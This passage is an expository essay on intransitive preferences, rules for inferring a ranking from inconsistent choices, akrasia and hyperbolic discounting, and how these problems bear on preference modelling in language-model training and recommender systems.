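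In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) says he has put similar comparisons to thousands of people at lectures. He estimates that well over 95% thought a pain was better than a slightly milder one that lasted two, three or five times as long. A similar share thought a very long life with sixteen mosquito bites a month was better than one with fifteen bites a month and two years of torture.

In Temkin's view, people apply different standards to different comparisons. When they compare two pains of nearly equal intensity, they roughly multiply intensity by duration. When they compare torture with mosquito bites, they refuse to add up the bites, because a mosquito bite does so little harm to a life. If the value of a life depended only on what it contained, we could give each life a number, and "better than" would be transitive, just as "greater than" is for numbers. But if the factors that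 matter can change depending on what a life is compared with, there is no reason to expect "better than" to be transitive.

Temkin used to conclude that an intransitive preference isn't a mistake, but now thinks he put this too strongly. Transitivity, the judgement about similar pains and the judgement about torture can't all be true, and he finds each of them very hard to give up. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* gives a reason to distrust the intuitions behind the cycle, which it attributes partly to a mental shortcut. People ignore the respect in which two options are similar, here intensity, and decide by the other, duration. Tversky's rule of thumb for lotteries works similarly. If the shortcut explains why people judge as they do about neighbouring pains, those judgements are poor evidence of what is better, and the cycle is more likely to be an error.

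Baumann defends rational cycles with a more everyday example. Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. An extra $2 hardly matters to him, but an extra $4 does. So he prefers spaghetti to pizza and saltimbocca to spaghetti, but pizza to saltimbocca. Baumann scores each comparison by adding the advantage in taste to the advantage in price.

| Comparison | Taste | Price | Total |
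|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Unlike the differences in taste, the differences in price don't add up, since $4 counts 799 times as much as $2. Baumann thinks cycles can be rational when a person has more than one criterion and at least one of them works the way price does for Fred. But he thinks a man who cares only about taste is irrational if he prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana. Baumann considers Fred rational, but Fred has no best option, so he should just pick a lunch.

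One could reply that Fred should judge each lunch as a whole and then compare his three verdicts. Baumann answers that no option has a value by itself, because wanting something always means wanting it more than something else. Yet the display experiments described earlier suggest that Fred's preferences might stop being cyclic if he judged the lunches this way, though that wouldn't show which way of judging is correct.

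### Describing the options more finely

Some cycles disappear when an observer learns more about the options. Gustafsson discusses a person who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. She is a coward if she stays at home when she could have gone mountaineering, but not if she stays at home when she could have gone to Rome. So "home" and "home as a coward" are different options, and her ranking from best to worst is home, Rome, mountaineering, home as a coward. The options of the polite guest who declined the last apple had to be redescribed in the same way.

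But this method can remove any cycle if every difference counts. As Baumann points out, we could treat "pizza when compared with spaghetti" and "pizza when compared with saltimbocca" as different options. If we do the same for the other two lunches, Fred has six options in three pairs that share no options. He no longer violates transitivity, because no choices within these pairs could violate it. An observer who knew that someone preferred A to B and B to C could then infer nothing about A and C, and predicting unobserved choices was one of the main reasons for fitting a utility function.

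Gustafsson proposes that we treat two outcomes as the same exactly when a rational person would have to be indifferent between them. A person may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about which alternative was available. Transitivity then rules out some preferences again. But to apply it, an observer needs a view about what it is reasonable to care about, and he can't get that from a record of choices.

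He can at least test whether cowardice explains the cycle. Suppose the traveller has just proved her courage on a harder climb and must choose between staying at home and climbing another mountain. If she stays at home, her choices fit the transitive ranking. If she chooses the mountain, the cycle remains and cowardice does not explain it.

### What an observer should do with a cycle

How an observer should treat a cycle depends on which of these explanations fits it, and the person's own reaction is useful evidence. Tversky's participants were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. They had made a mistake by their own standard, so an observer choosing for them could reasonably try to correct it. But he would need to know more than the cycle to decide which preference to reverse. The self-torturer's cycle contains 1,001 preferences, and reversing any one of them would break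 it. If he reverses her preference for 0 over 1000, her ranking becomes transitive but has agony at the top. The next section considers rules for choosing which preference to give up.

If the options differ in a way that matters to the person, as they do for the traveller who doesn't want to be a coward, her preferences don't need correcting. The observer should instead describe the options better.

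If Fred understands his cycle and stands by it, and Baumann is right that this is rational, there is no overall ranking to find. An observer can still say which lunch Fred prefers in each pair, but not which of the three he wants most. What Fred eats won't show which he wants most either. Temkin notes that people often narrow down a long list, such as seven cars, by comparing two at a time and discarding the loser, a method that depends on transitivity. If Fred chooses his lunch this way, he will always end up with whichever of the three he considers last.

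## Recovering a ranking from choices that run in a circle

Someone who has to choose on another person's behalf sometimes has to resolve a preference cycle. Economists have proposed several rules for deriving a ranking from inconsistent choices, but they can produce different rankings for the same person. To compare the rules, suppose the smoker's friend asks her to choose between the options in each pair of four, ten times per pair, over several months. The options are quitting (A), cutting down (B), carrying on as she is (C) and smoking twice as much (D).

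| Pair | Her choices |
|---|---|
| A or B | A 9 times, B once |
| B or C | B 8 times, C twice |
| C or A | C 6 times, A 4 times |
| D or any of the others | never D, in 30 choices |

More often than not, she chooses quitting over cutting down, cutting down over carrying on, and carrying on over quitting, which is the same cycle as before. Her friend can tell that she doesn't want to smoke twice as much, but can't tell which of the other three options she wants most.

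### The ranking that contradicts the fewest choices

One approach is to find the ranking that contradicts the fewest of her 60 choices. That ranking is A, B, C, D, which requires her friend to treat nine choices as mistakes: the one time she picked B over A, the two times she picked C over B, and the six times she picked C over A.

| Ranking | A or B | B or C | C or A | Choices contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
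| A, B, C, D | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| C, A, B, D | 1 | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| B, C, A, D | 9 | 2 | 4 | 15 |

The other three orders of A, B and C contradict 15, 17 and 21 choices, and moving D up the ranking contradicts ten more for each option it passes.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, extend this rule to menus of any size by counting how many options on the menu rank above the one the person picked. Picking the second-best of ten options adds 1 to the count, and picking the worst adds 9. Their swaps index is the lowest average count that any ranking can achieve, which here is 9/60, or 0.15. A high value is a reason to be cautious about the ranking. Lu and Netzer, in *The swaps index for consumer choice*, later extended the method to consumers who choose among infinitely many bundles of goods.

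The main argument for the rule is a theorem about people who have a true ranking but make errors. If such a person picks the better of any two options more often than the worse, the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices is her true one. When the choices are between pairs, this is because any other ranking must have two neighbouring options in the wrong order, and swapping them reduces the number of contradicted choices. An observer can keep swapping until he reaches the true ranking. The theorem covers anyone whose choices fit the formula for noisy rationality, but not someone who overlooks good options so often that she rarely picks them.

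The smoker's choices don't fit the theorem either, if we take their frequencies at face value. Her true ranking would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. Her friend could reply that the six choices of C over A were partly luck. Someone who picks A over C 55% of the time will still pick C at least six times in about a quarter of ten-choice tests. But if the proportions were the same after a thousand choices per pair, luck would be a poor explanation. The rule would still give the ranking A, B, C, D, but the theorem wouldn't support it.

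Counting contradictions can also give a terrible answer. Suppose that Quinn's self-torturer prefers the higher setting, and the money that comes with it, in every pair except 0 and 1000. A ranking that runs from 1000 down to 0 contradicts only her preference for 0 over 1000. The rule counts that preference once, however much it matters to her, so it ranks the most painful setting first and treats her wish to be free of the pain as the mistake.

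### Ranking only what she never contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a much more cautious rule, which they call unambiguous choice. X ranks above Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available. For the smoker, this rule ranks A, B and C above D and leaves every other pair unranked. Her single choice of B over A would leave that pair unranked even if she had chosen A the other 9,999 times out of 10,000.

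Bernheim and Rangel made their rule cautious because they don't want to guess at preferences hidden behind the choices. If she chose an option from a menu, the rule never ranks another option on that menu above it. They prove that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs.

A choice counts as a mistake only when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. In one of Bernheim and Rangel's examples, American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, though they know traffic comes from the right. An observer should not infer from this that they want to be run over, but should set such choices aside and rely on the ones pedestrians make when they notice the traffic.

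Suppose the smoker's friend discovers that he muddled the question the one time she picked B over A. He drops that answer, and A ranks above B. If he finds similar reasons to drop her two choices of C over B, then B ranks above C. A still doesn't rank above C, because unambiguous choice isn't always transitive. If he also dropped her four choices of A over C, the cycle would come back, with A above B, B above C, and C above A.

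Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation never forms a cycle, but the proof assumes that the observer knows what the person would choose from every menu, including one with A, B and C together. She has to pick something from that menu, and if she picks A, C is no longer unambiguously chosen over A, which breaks the cycle. Her friend has asked her only about pairs, so the proof doesn't guarantee that he will avoid a cycle.

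Apesteguia and Ballester describe a kind of record for which the two rules conflict. Suppose a different person makes 100 choices. She picks A over B 48 times, B over C 48 times, and C over A twice. She also picks B the two times she is offered all three. The ranking A, B, C contradicts only four of these choices. But she has never picked A when C was available, so unambiguous choice puts C above A.

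### The transitive core

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, starts from a complete set of preferences between pairs, cycles included, and keeps only the preferences that no third option conflicts with. Write X ≿ Y if the person ranks X at least as high as Y. Then X ranks at least as high as Y in the transitive core if, for every option Z:

- Z ≿ X implies Z ≿ Y, and
- Y ≿ Z implies X ≿ Z.

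To apply this to the smoker, her friend can treat the option she chose more often in each pair as the one she prefers. She prefers C to A, so for A to rank above B, the first condition requires her to rank C at least as high as B. But she prefers B to C, so the transitive core drops her preference for A over B. It drops the other two preferences in the cycle for the same reason. It keeps A, B and C above D, because everything she ranks at least as high as any of those three also ranks above D, and D ranks above none of the other options.

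Nishimura himself treats mixed choices as a sign of indifference, so on his reading the smoker is indifferent between A, B and C and prefers each of them to D. Those preferences are already transitive, so the transitive core doesn't change them. But it would be odd to call someone indifferent if they pick quitting over cutting down nine times out of ten.

Nishimura defends the transitive core with six axioms for any rule that infers a ranking from preferences between pairs:

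- Prudence: infer that X ranks at least as high as Y only if the person's choices show it.
- Revealed preference: keep every preference that is not part of a cycle.
- Neutrality: the names of the options make no difference.
- Inverse: if all the preferences are reversed, so is the inferred ranking.
- Downward consistency: a ranking of X over Y inferred from many options must also follow from any smaller set that includes both.
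- Upward consistency: a ranking of X over Y that follows from every set of three that includes them must also follow from all the options together.

He proves that the transitive core is the only rule that satisfies all six. Such a rule can't rank options within a cycle of three. If it kept A over B, neutrality would require it to keep B over C, since the two preferences occupy the same position in the cycle. Transitivity would then put A above C, which would violate prudence because she prefers C to A.

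The transitive core gives more information when the problem is that options are hard to tell apart. Suppose the smoker tries ten blends of tobacco, each slightly milder than the last, and notices a difference only between blends at least five steps apart. She is indifferent between the first and second blends. But she prefers the first to the sixth and can't tell the second from the sixth, so the transitive core puts the first above the second. Similar comparisons separate every pair of neighbours, which gives a complete ranking from strongest to mildest. Nishimura proves a general version of this result.

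For the self-torturer who prefers the higher setting in every pair but one, the transitive core does little better than counting contradictions. It drops her preference for 0 over 1000, along with every other preference that involves either setting, because 0 and 1000 form a cycle with each setting between them. It keeps the rest, so 999 ranks above 998, and so on down to 1. Nishimura discusses preferences with this structure and suggests that the one exception may be a mistake, but the self-torturer's preference for 0 over 1000 is the one we have most reason to respect.

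Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, look for the preferences a person is sure of when the options include lotteries. Their rational core must also satisfy the independence axiom: if she prefers P to Q, she must prefer a coin toss between P and R to a coin toss between Q and R. They show that taking the transitive core and then dropping whatever breaks independence gives the rational core. So the rational core can't restore any of the smoker's preferences between A, B and C.

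### Keeping the cycle

All these rules give up on some part of the smoker's cycle. The alternative is to represent it as it is, with a function that takes two options at a time. Let v(x,y) measure how strongly she prefers x to y, with

v(x,y) = −v(y,x)

An ordinary utility function is the special case in which v(x,y) = u(x) − u(y). Strengths of preference then add up along a chain of options, which makes cycles impossible. Without that restriction, v can represent any pattern of preferences between pairs. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn used such functions to develop a theory of choice between lotteries.

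Her friend can set v(x,y) to the share of times she picked x over y, minus one half. This gives v(A,B) = 0.4, v(B,C) = 0.3 and v(C,A) = 0.1, while A, B and C each score 0.5 against D. No single option is unbeaten, because she prefers something else to each of them. But there is always a lottery over the options that no option beats on average. In a cycle of three, each option's chance is proportional to the strength of her preference between the other two. A, B and C therefore get chances in the ratio 0.3 to 0.1 to 0.4, which is 37.5%, 12.5% and 50%. The lottery's average score against each option confirms this:

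- against A: 0.125 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0
- against B: 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0
- against C: 0.375 × (−0.1) + 0.125 × 0.3 = 0
- against D: 0.5

The percentages depend on how her friend measures strength of preference. If he uses the logarithm of the odds instead of the share minus one half, the chances become about 35%, 10% and 55%.

This method takes a nine-to-one split as a strong preference and a six-to-four split as a weak one, and it treats no choice as a mistake. The rule that counts contradictions, by contrast, treats her one choice of B over A and all six of her choices of C over A as mistakes. If her friend ranks the options by counting contradictions, he should help her quit, but if he uses the lottery, he will most likely leave her to carry on smoking. Under either unambiguous choice or the transitive core, he can conclude only that he shouldn't encourage her to smoke more.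 Asking her more questions of the same kind won't settle the matter if her answers keep the same proportions.

A lottery is a strange way to decide whether to quit smoking, because the smoker will make the decision only once, and if the draw comes out as A, she would usually rather have C. A lottery makes more sense for repeated choices, such as lunch. Baumann's scores for Fred's lunches already compare the dishes in pairs, and they give a lottery of about 37.5% pizza, 25% spaghetti and 37.5% saltimbocca. Over a month of lunches, no single dish would beat that mixture on average.

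### Cycles in the training of language models

Developers of language models face a similar choice between a single ranking and a two-place function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

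P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(Y) − r(X)))

This is the formula for noisy rationality with two options. It gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent a cycle. Suppose A, B, C and D were four answers and the smoker's record were the training data. The best-fitting scores would rank them A, B, C, D, but they would understate two of the preferences and reverse another. They would predict that people prefer A to B 63% of the time instead of the true 90%, B to C 53% instead of 80%, and A to C 67% instead of 40%.

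*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on the general preference model, which gives each answer a list of numbers instead of one score and compares two answers using a function of both lists. In the simplest version, every answer is a point on a circle and beats any answer less than half a turn behind it, so three evenly spaced answers form a cycle.

But D can't be placed anywhere on the circle. It would lose to A, B and C only if all three lay within the half turn ahead of it, and points that close together can't form a cycle. Huang and colleagues prove the corresponding result that two numbers per answer are too few to represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. They also prove that, however long the lists are, some cycles leave no position for such an answer. They therefore add an ordinary score to the two-place function, so that the score can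 put one answer above or below the whole cycle.

In a test on artificial data, three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The two-number version of the general preference model failed to learn the cycle. The hybrid learned the pattern faster than a four-number version and ended up more accurate. The gains were small on RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models can tell good answers from bad ones. With a small language model as its base, the hybrid scored 57.63%, against 55.93% for a one-score model. With a larger base, it scored 70.95%, against 70.10%. The benchmark has answers that count as correct, so these gains don't show that people's preferences run in cycles.

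Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, report a much larger gain from training with a general preference model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge its answers against reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. After adjustment for length, their model won 56.51% of the comparisons. The same base model won 41.92% when trained with a one-score reward and a similar algorithm.

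Umer and colleagues credit the gain to measuring several dimensions of quality separately and rescaling them, so that the model can't raise its reward by improving on one and neglecting the rest. The ability to represent cycles probably isn't the reason, and their comparisons with older training algorithms support this. With one of those algorithms, replacing a one-score reward with a general preference model, which can represent cycles, lowered the adjusted win rate from 42.55% to 39.45%.

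A developer who has a two-place function must still decide which answers the language model should give. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced, applies the idea of the unbeaten lottery. It trains the model to produce a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) object that this is too pessimistic because it prepares the model for the worst possible opponent. They propose starting from one answer and repeatedly moving to another, with a higher probability of moving to answers that people prefer to the current one. The proportion of time spent on each answer eventually stabilizes.

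If the original model produces A, B and C equally often, and we measure strength of preference by the logarithm of the odds, Koriyama and Liang's method gives about 43% A, 26% B and 31% C. On the same scale, the unbeaten lottery gave C 55%. Much of the difference comes from staying close to the original model, since Nash learning with its usual penalty also favours A, at about 48%. So even developers who agree to keep the cycle can produce models that favour different answers.

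In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should align AI systems with explicit principles rather than with the choices people make, because people are better at stating rational principles than at following them. Tversky's participants, whose choices broke a rule they thought they followed, fit this description. But a developer who adopts transitivity as a principle must still decide which of the three preferences in the circle to give up.

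### Cycles that come from pooling people

Training data usually combine the choices of many people, so the combined data can contain a cycle even if no individual's preferences do. Three annotators who rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB produce the same pattern as the dissertation adviser whose ranking of three meeting places changed with the day. Each annotator's ranking is transitive, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Nishimura analyses such cycles as a problem of majority voting.

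None of these annotators has made a mistake, so a rule designed to find mistakes will misdescribe them. The unbeaten lottery also serves them poorly, because it picks each answer a third of the time and so gives each person their favourite only one time in three. A developer who could tell the users apart could give each of them their favourite every time. Koriyama and Liang likewise note that one reward function can't always summarise the preferences of annotators who differ.

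The triangle inequality implies that if everyone in a large pool is transitive and chooses without error, the three majority shares in a cycle can't add up to more than 2. The three annotators' shares add up to exactly 2. The smoker's add up to 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6, or 2.3, so disagreement alone could not produce her pattern in a large pool. But a total of 2 or less doesn't rule out individual cycles, because people whose cycles run in opposite directions can cancel each other out. To find out whether individuals' preferences are cyclic, the developer would have to ask the same people to make the same comparisons several times.

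## Akrasia: inferring wants from actions the person judges worse

A person's choices can fit a single ranking and still go against her own view of what is best. The smoker who lit up at 19 work breaks out of 20 seemed to strongly prefer smoking, but each time she may have thought it better to abstain. Philosophers call this behaviour akrasia, a Greek word for lack of self-control. Before correcting for it, an observer has to distinguish it from several things that look like it, and then decide whether the person's actions or her judgement is the better guide to what she wants.

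### What counts as akrasia

The usual starting point is a definition that Donald Davidson published in 1970. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) presents it, a person acts akratically in doing something if and only if

- she does it intentionally,
- she believes that she could do something else instead, and
- she judges that, all things considered, the other thing would be better.

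An action is akratic only if the person judges it worse, all things considered, than an available alternative. Someone who picks chocolate mousse over dry cereal, knowing that the cereal is healthier, isn't akratic if she thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall.

People who act in ignorance aren't akratic either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* gives Davidson's example of a man who thinks it best not to send a valentine to Margery Morningstar. He sends one to Margery Eveningstar, not knowing that she is the same woman. He has sent Morningstar a valentine, but not intentionally.

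Akratic action must also be free, which rules out compulsion. If Medea, in the Greek myth, was powerless against her emotions, as the philosopher R. M. Hare thought, then her action was not akratic. But people often give in to temptation without losing control of themselves. J. L. Austin remarked that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," and imagined taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner that provided one per person.

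Nick Heather considers addiction a special kind of akrasia, in which people consistently act against both their present judgement and their earlier resolutions. Edmund Henden disagrees, because addicts often take a drug out of habit even when they no longer enjoy it, and many make an effort to abstain that would be enough for most other tasks. If Henden is right about the smoker, her 19 cigarettes are poor evidence of how much she enjoys smoking.

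A change of mind also differs from akrasia, because Davidson's third condition concerns what she judges at the moment she acts. If she decides at a break that one cigarette is worth it and regrets it an hour later, she has changed her mind twice but has not been akratic. An observer who hears only what she says before and after the break can't tell whether she changed her mind or acted against her judgment.

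Hare denied that akrasia is possible. He held that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something will do it if she can. So a smoker who says that she ought to quit, and doesn't, must either be unable to quit or mean only that other people think she should. Hare concluded that the surest way to learn someone's moral principles is to study what they do. This is close to revealed preference, but it infers judgements from actions rather than preferences.

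Davidson was certain that akrasia exists, but he had to reconcile it with two principles that he found plausible. The first is that a person who judges one option better than another also wants it more. The second is that a person who wants one option more, and thinks she is free to take either, will take that one if she intentionally takes either. Together they seem to let an observer infer a person's judgement directly from her intentional choices. Davidson's solution was to distinguish two kinds of judgement. On his account, the akratic smoker judges that all the considerations together favour abstaining, but never concludes outright that abstaining is better. Similarly, a detective can think that all the evidence so far points to the colonel without concluding that the colonel did it.

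Michael Bratman objected with the example of a depressed man who is deep into a bottle of wine and has to get up early. The man insists not just that the reasons favor abstaining but that abstaining would be best, and he keeps drinking anyway. This certainly seems possible. One response is to drop the principle that people most want what they judge best. Alfred Mele argues that a want can be much stronger than the person's evaluation of its object warrants, for instance because the reward is close. If so, the smoker's choices show which of her wants was strongest at the time, and an observer needs other evidence to learn what she judged best.

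In ordinary speech, weakness of will often means something other than akrasia. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) defines it as unreasonably abandoning a resolution because of the very desires the person made it to withstand. Holton imagines a man who is convinced he should give up meat but cheerfully admits he has never intended to. This man is akratic but not weak-willed. A smoker who resolves on Monday to quit, then persuades herself on Tuesday that quitting is pointless and lights up, is weak-willed but not akratic, because she no longer thinks quitting is best. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May later concluded from experiments that the ordinary notion is looser and depends on a variety of factors. A friend who knew of the smoker's resolution and saw her light up would know she had broken it, but he would have to ask whether she still thought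 quitting was best.

### Whether the act or the judgement speaks for the person

Harry Frankfurt's example of the unwilling addict makes it seem obvious that an observer should go by the person's judgement rather than his action. The addict wants a drug and takes it, but he also wants not to act on that desire. Brown quotes Frankfurt's description of him as a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". Frankfurt calls the addict's wish not to act on his desire a second-order volition, meaning a desire about which desires should move one to act. This is narrower than a second-order desire. A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take the drug.

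Frankfurt contrasted the unwilling addict with two others. A willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would not want to be moved by anything else. A third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. All three could buy the same amount of the drug at the same price, so an observer could not tell from their purchases that only the unwilling addict wants to be rescued.

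But a second-order desire is still a desire, and a person can doubt it too. The smoker may want to be rid of her craving, and also wish that she cared less about what her doctor thinks and could smoke in peace. Frankfurt later answered that the series of higher-order desires ends when a person identifies with a desire wholeheartedly, but this doesn't help with someone who remains ambivalent.

Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder used Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn to argue that a person's act can represent them better than their judgement does. Huck is travelling with Jim, who is escaping slavery. Huck decides that he ought to turn Jim in and sets off to do so, but when he meets two slave hunters he lies to protect Jim. Arpaly and Schroeder call this inverse akrasia, meaning that Huck acts against his judgement and the act is the better of the two. They think readers see Huck as a good boy, not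 as a bad boy who did one good deed by accident. According to a review of Arpaly's book *Unprincipled Virtue* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to the right moral reasons, even though he can't recognise them as moral. A helper who made Huck's behaviour match his judgement would send Jim back into slavery.

In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton doubts this reading. When Twain read the episode aloud on tour, he introduced it as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Holton thinks Huck is torn between his conscience and a heartfelt motive that he already recognises as moral. If so, Huck is divided about what is right, rather than simply acting against what he thinks right.

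Arpaly has another example that doesn't depend on how we read Twain. Emily has always thought it best to finish a PhD in chemistry. Her talents don't suit the work, and she has become restless and sad, but whenever she reconsiders she discounts these feelings and decides to carry on. Then one day she impulsively quits. Arpaly thinks that Emily acts rationally without knowing it, because "an agent's best judgment is just another belief" and quitting fits most of Emily's other beliefs and desires.

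Defenders of the traditional view reply that someone who ignores her own conclusion about what she has most reason to do has reasoned badly, even if things turn out well. Emily may have reasoned badly in this sense, but that gives an adviser no reason to tell her to go back to the laboratory.

An observer therefore can't always trust a person's judgement over her behaviour. He needs to know how she reached that judgement. Emily dismissed her own unhappiness, which was among the best evidence she had. If the smoker has considered how much she enjoys smoking and how hard stopping would be, and still thinks it best to quit, her judgement deserves more weight than Emily's. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* goes further, arguing that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should stop talking about real selves.

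### Preferences that reverse as a reward gets closer

Economists and computer scientists usually replace akrasia with time inconsistency, which is easier to calculate. People are time-inconsistent when they plan one thing for later but prefer another when the time comes, even though they have learned nothing new. The psychiatrist George Ainslie traced much of this to hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. In the simplest version, a reward d days away is worth its full value divided by 1 + d.

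Suppose someone can have $100 on a certain day or $110 the day after.

| Days until the $100 | Present value of $100 | Present value of $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100/31 = 3.23 | 110/32 = 3.44 |
| 9 | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 |
| 0 | 100/1 = 100 | 110/2 = 55 |

A month ahead, she plans to wait for the $110. Nine days ahead she is indifferent, and when the $100 is closer than that, she prefers it. Standard economic models avoid this reversal by multiplying value by the same factor for each day of delay. If the factor is 0.95, the $110 is always worth 1.045 times as much as the $100, because 110 × 0.95 is 104.5, so she will wait whether the choice is a month away or immediate.

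Dividing by 1 + d halves the value of anything a day away, which is extreme, so researchers usually divide by 1 + kd, where k measures how steeply the person discounts. With k = 0.2 the reversal comes five days ahead, and with k = 0.1 or less she never strictly prefers the $100.

Holton describes a smoker who would rather give up soon than not, but just before each cigarette prefers smoking it to resisting. She can always satisfy both preferences by giving up after the next cigarette, so she keeps postponing and never gives up. Her preferences change when a cigarette is near, unlike those of the smokers Tenenbaum and Raffman describe.

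The discounting model leaves out much of what philosophers mean by akrasia. At any moment, the discounter has one ranking of her options and acts on it, and the model contains no separate judgement for her to act against. When she takes the $100, she may think it the better choice, in which case she has changed her mind and isn't akratic.

It also contains no struggle. Holton points out that keeping a resolution usually feels like an effort, and that people who restrain their emotions or thoughts show physical signs of effort, such as a faster pulse. He argues that willpower wouldn't feel like this if it were just a stronger desire outweighing a weaker one. Many akratic acts, such as Huck's protecting Jim, also have little to do with how soon a reward arrives.

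The reversal also doesn't show which preference an observer should respect. Researchers who use the model generally assume it is the one the person has well in advance, or the one based on each option's value before discounting.

### Inferring temptation from a walk to lunch

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built hyperbolic discounting into a program that infers preferences from behaviour, so that it would recognise systematic lapses instead of treating them as preferences. In their examples, simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat.

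Alice and Beth both prefer a vegetarian cafe to a donut shop. The shortest route to the cafe passes a donut shop, and another branch of the same shop is slightly closer to where they start. Alice is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee that her preference will change. She sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, reaches the donut shop and goes in. Beth is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her later choices correctly, so she takes a longer route that avoids the temptation.

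In a made-up example, a donut is worth 10 and a meal at the cafe is worth 20, and each value is divided by 1 plus the number of steps needed to reach it. The near donut shop is 5 steps from the start and the far one is 6. The cafe is 8 steps away by the short route, which passes the far donut shop, and 10 by the long one.

At the start, Alice values the cafe by the short route at 20/9 (2.22) and the near donut shop at 10/6 (1.67), so she heads for the cafe. But at the door of the far donut shop, she values a donut at 10 and the cafe, two steps further on, at only 20/3 (6.67), so she stops for the donut. Beth knows that if she takes the short route she will end up with a donut, which she values at 10/7 (1.43) from the start. She values the cafe by the long route at 20/11 (1.82), so she goes that way. If the long route were closed, she would go straight to the near donut shop.

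An observer can reason backwards from these routes. If a donut is worth 10 to Alice and k is 1, her route implies that the cafe is worth between 15 and 30 to her. She would have gone to the near donut shop if the cafe were worth less, and walked past the far one if it were worth more. If k is 0.5, the limits are about 14 and 20. If k is 0.1 or less, no value fits, and the observer has to explain her route in some other way. The route provides information about her preferences and her discounting together, but doesn't fix either one separately.

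The program developed by Evans and colleagues does this for many unknowns at once. It considers a large set of possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how steeply they discount, how randomly they act, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or consistent. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | route) ∝ P(route | person) × P(person)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(person) is the probability of each kind of person before the observer sees any behaviour, and P(route | person) is the probability that that kind of person takes that route. As in the formula for noisy rationality, people usually but not always take the option that seems best to them. The naive and sophisticated versions differ only in how a person predicts her next choice. The naive person assumes she will still weigh her options using the delays she sees now, while the sophisticated person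 knows that when she makes that choice, the delay to a nearby reward will be zero.

Explanations other than temptation can also account for the routes. If the noodle shop near the cafe is closed, Beth may have taken the long way round because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. Alice may have passed the near donut shop because she didn't know it was open, or because she likes the other branch better. When the observer has no background information about either woman, the program rates explanations like these above temptation. Temptation explains the routes only if the values fall within a narrow range, as they do in the example with made-up numbers.

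In the most striking result, a person eats donuts on two occasions and goes to the cafe on one. Under a method that allows only for random error, she appears to prefer donuts, and the trip to the cafe looks like a fluke. But on that trip she took Beth's detour, which makes little sense for someone who prefers donuts. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, and the figure rises if the observer starts out more confident that people don't act at random.

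Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the walker liked the cafe best gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the second, 71 people without that evidence wrote their own explanations, which mostly mentioned false beliefs and different preferences, much like the program's. In the third, 50 people saw the two donut trips and the detour to the cafe, and 54% concluded that the walker preferred the cafe.

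The paper gives a margin of 7 percentage points for this last figure. But by the usual formula, the 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14 points, so the true split may be even. An even split would still mean that many people don't simply count choices. The 54% can't confirm the program's 0.59, because 54% is the share of judges who reached a conclusion, while 0.59 is a degree of confidence in it. Agreement with human judges also doesn't show that an inference is correct, since the judges and the program could make the same mistake.

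Evans and colleagues called this early result, from a toy world, a first step. They wanted more realistic applications and a better standard than human judgement. They also had to tell the program which biases to consider, and a later section explains why it could not have learned these from behaviour alone. Later researchers studied a closely related problem in the recommender systems of social media and other online platforms. The main work described below is theoretical and examines how these systems' inferences can go wrong. It doesn't test a method for making better inferences about real users.

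### When longer sessions leave people worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a social media platform could harm its users even if its owners cared only about pleasing them, not about profit. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

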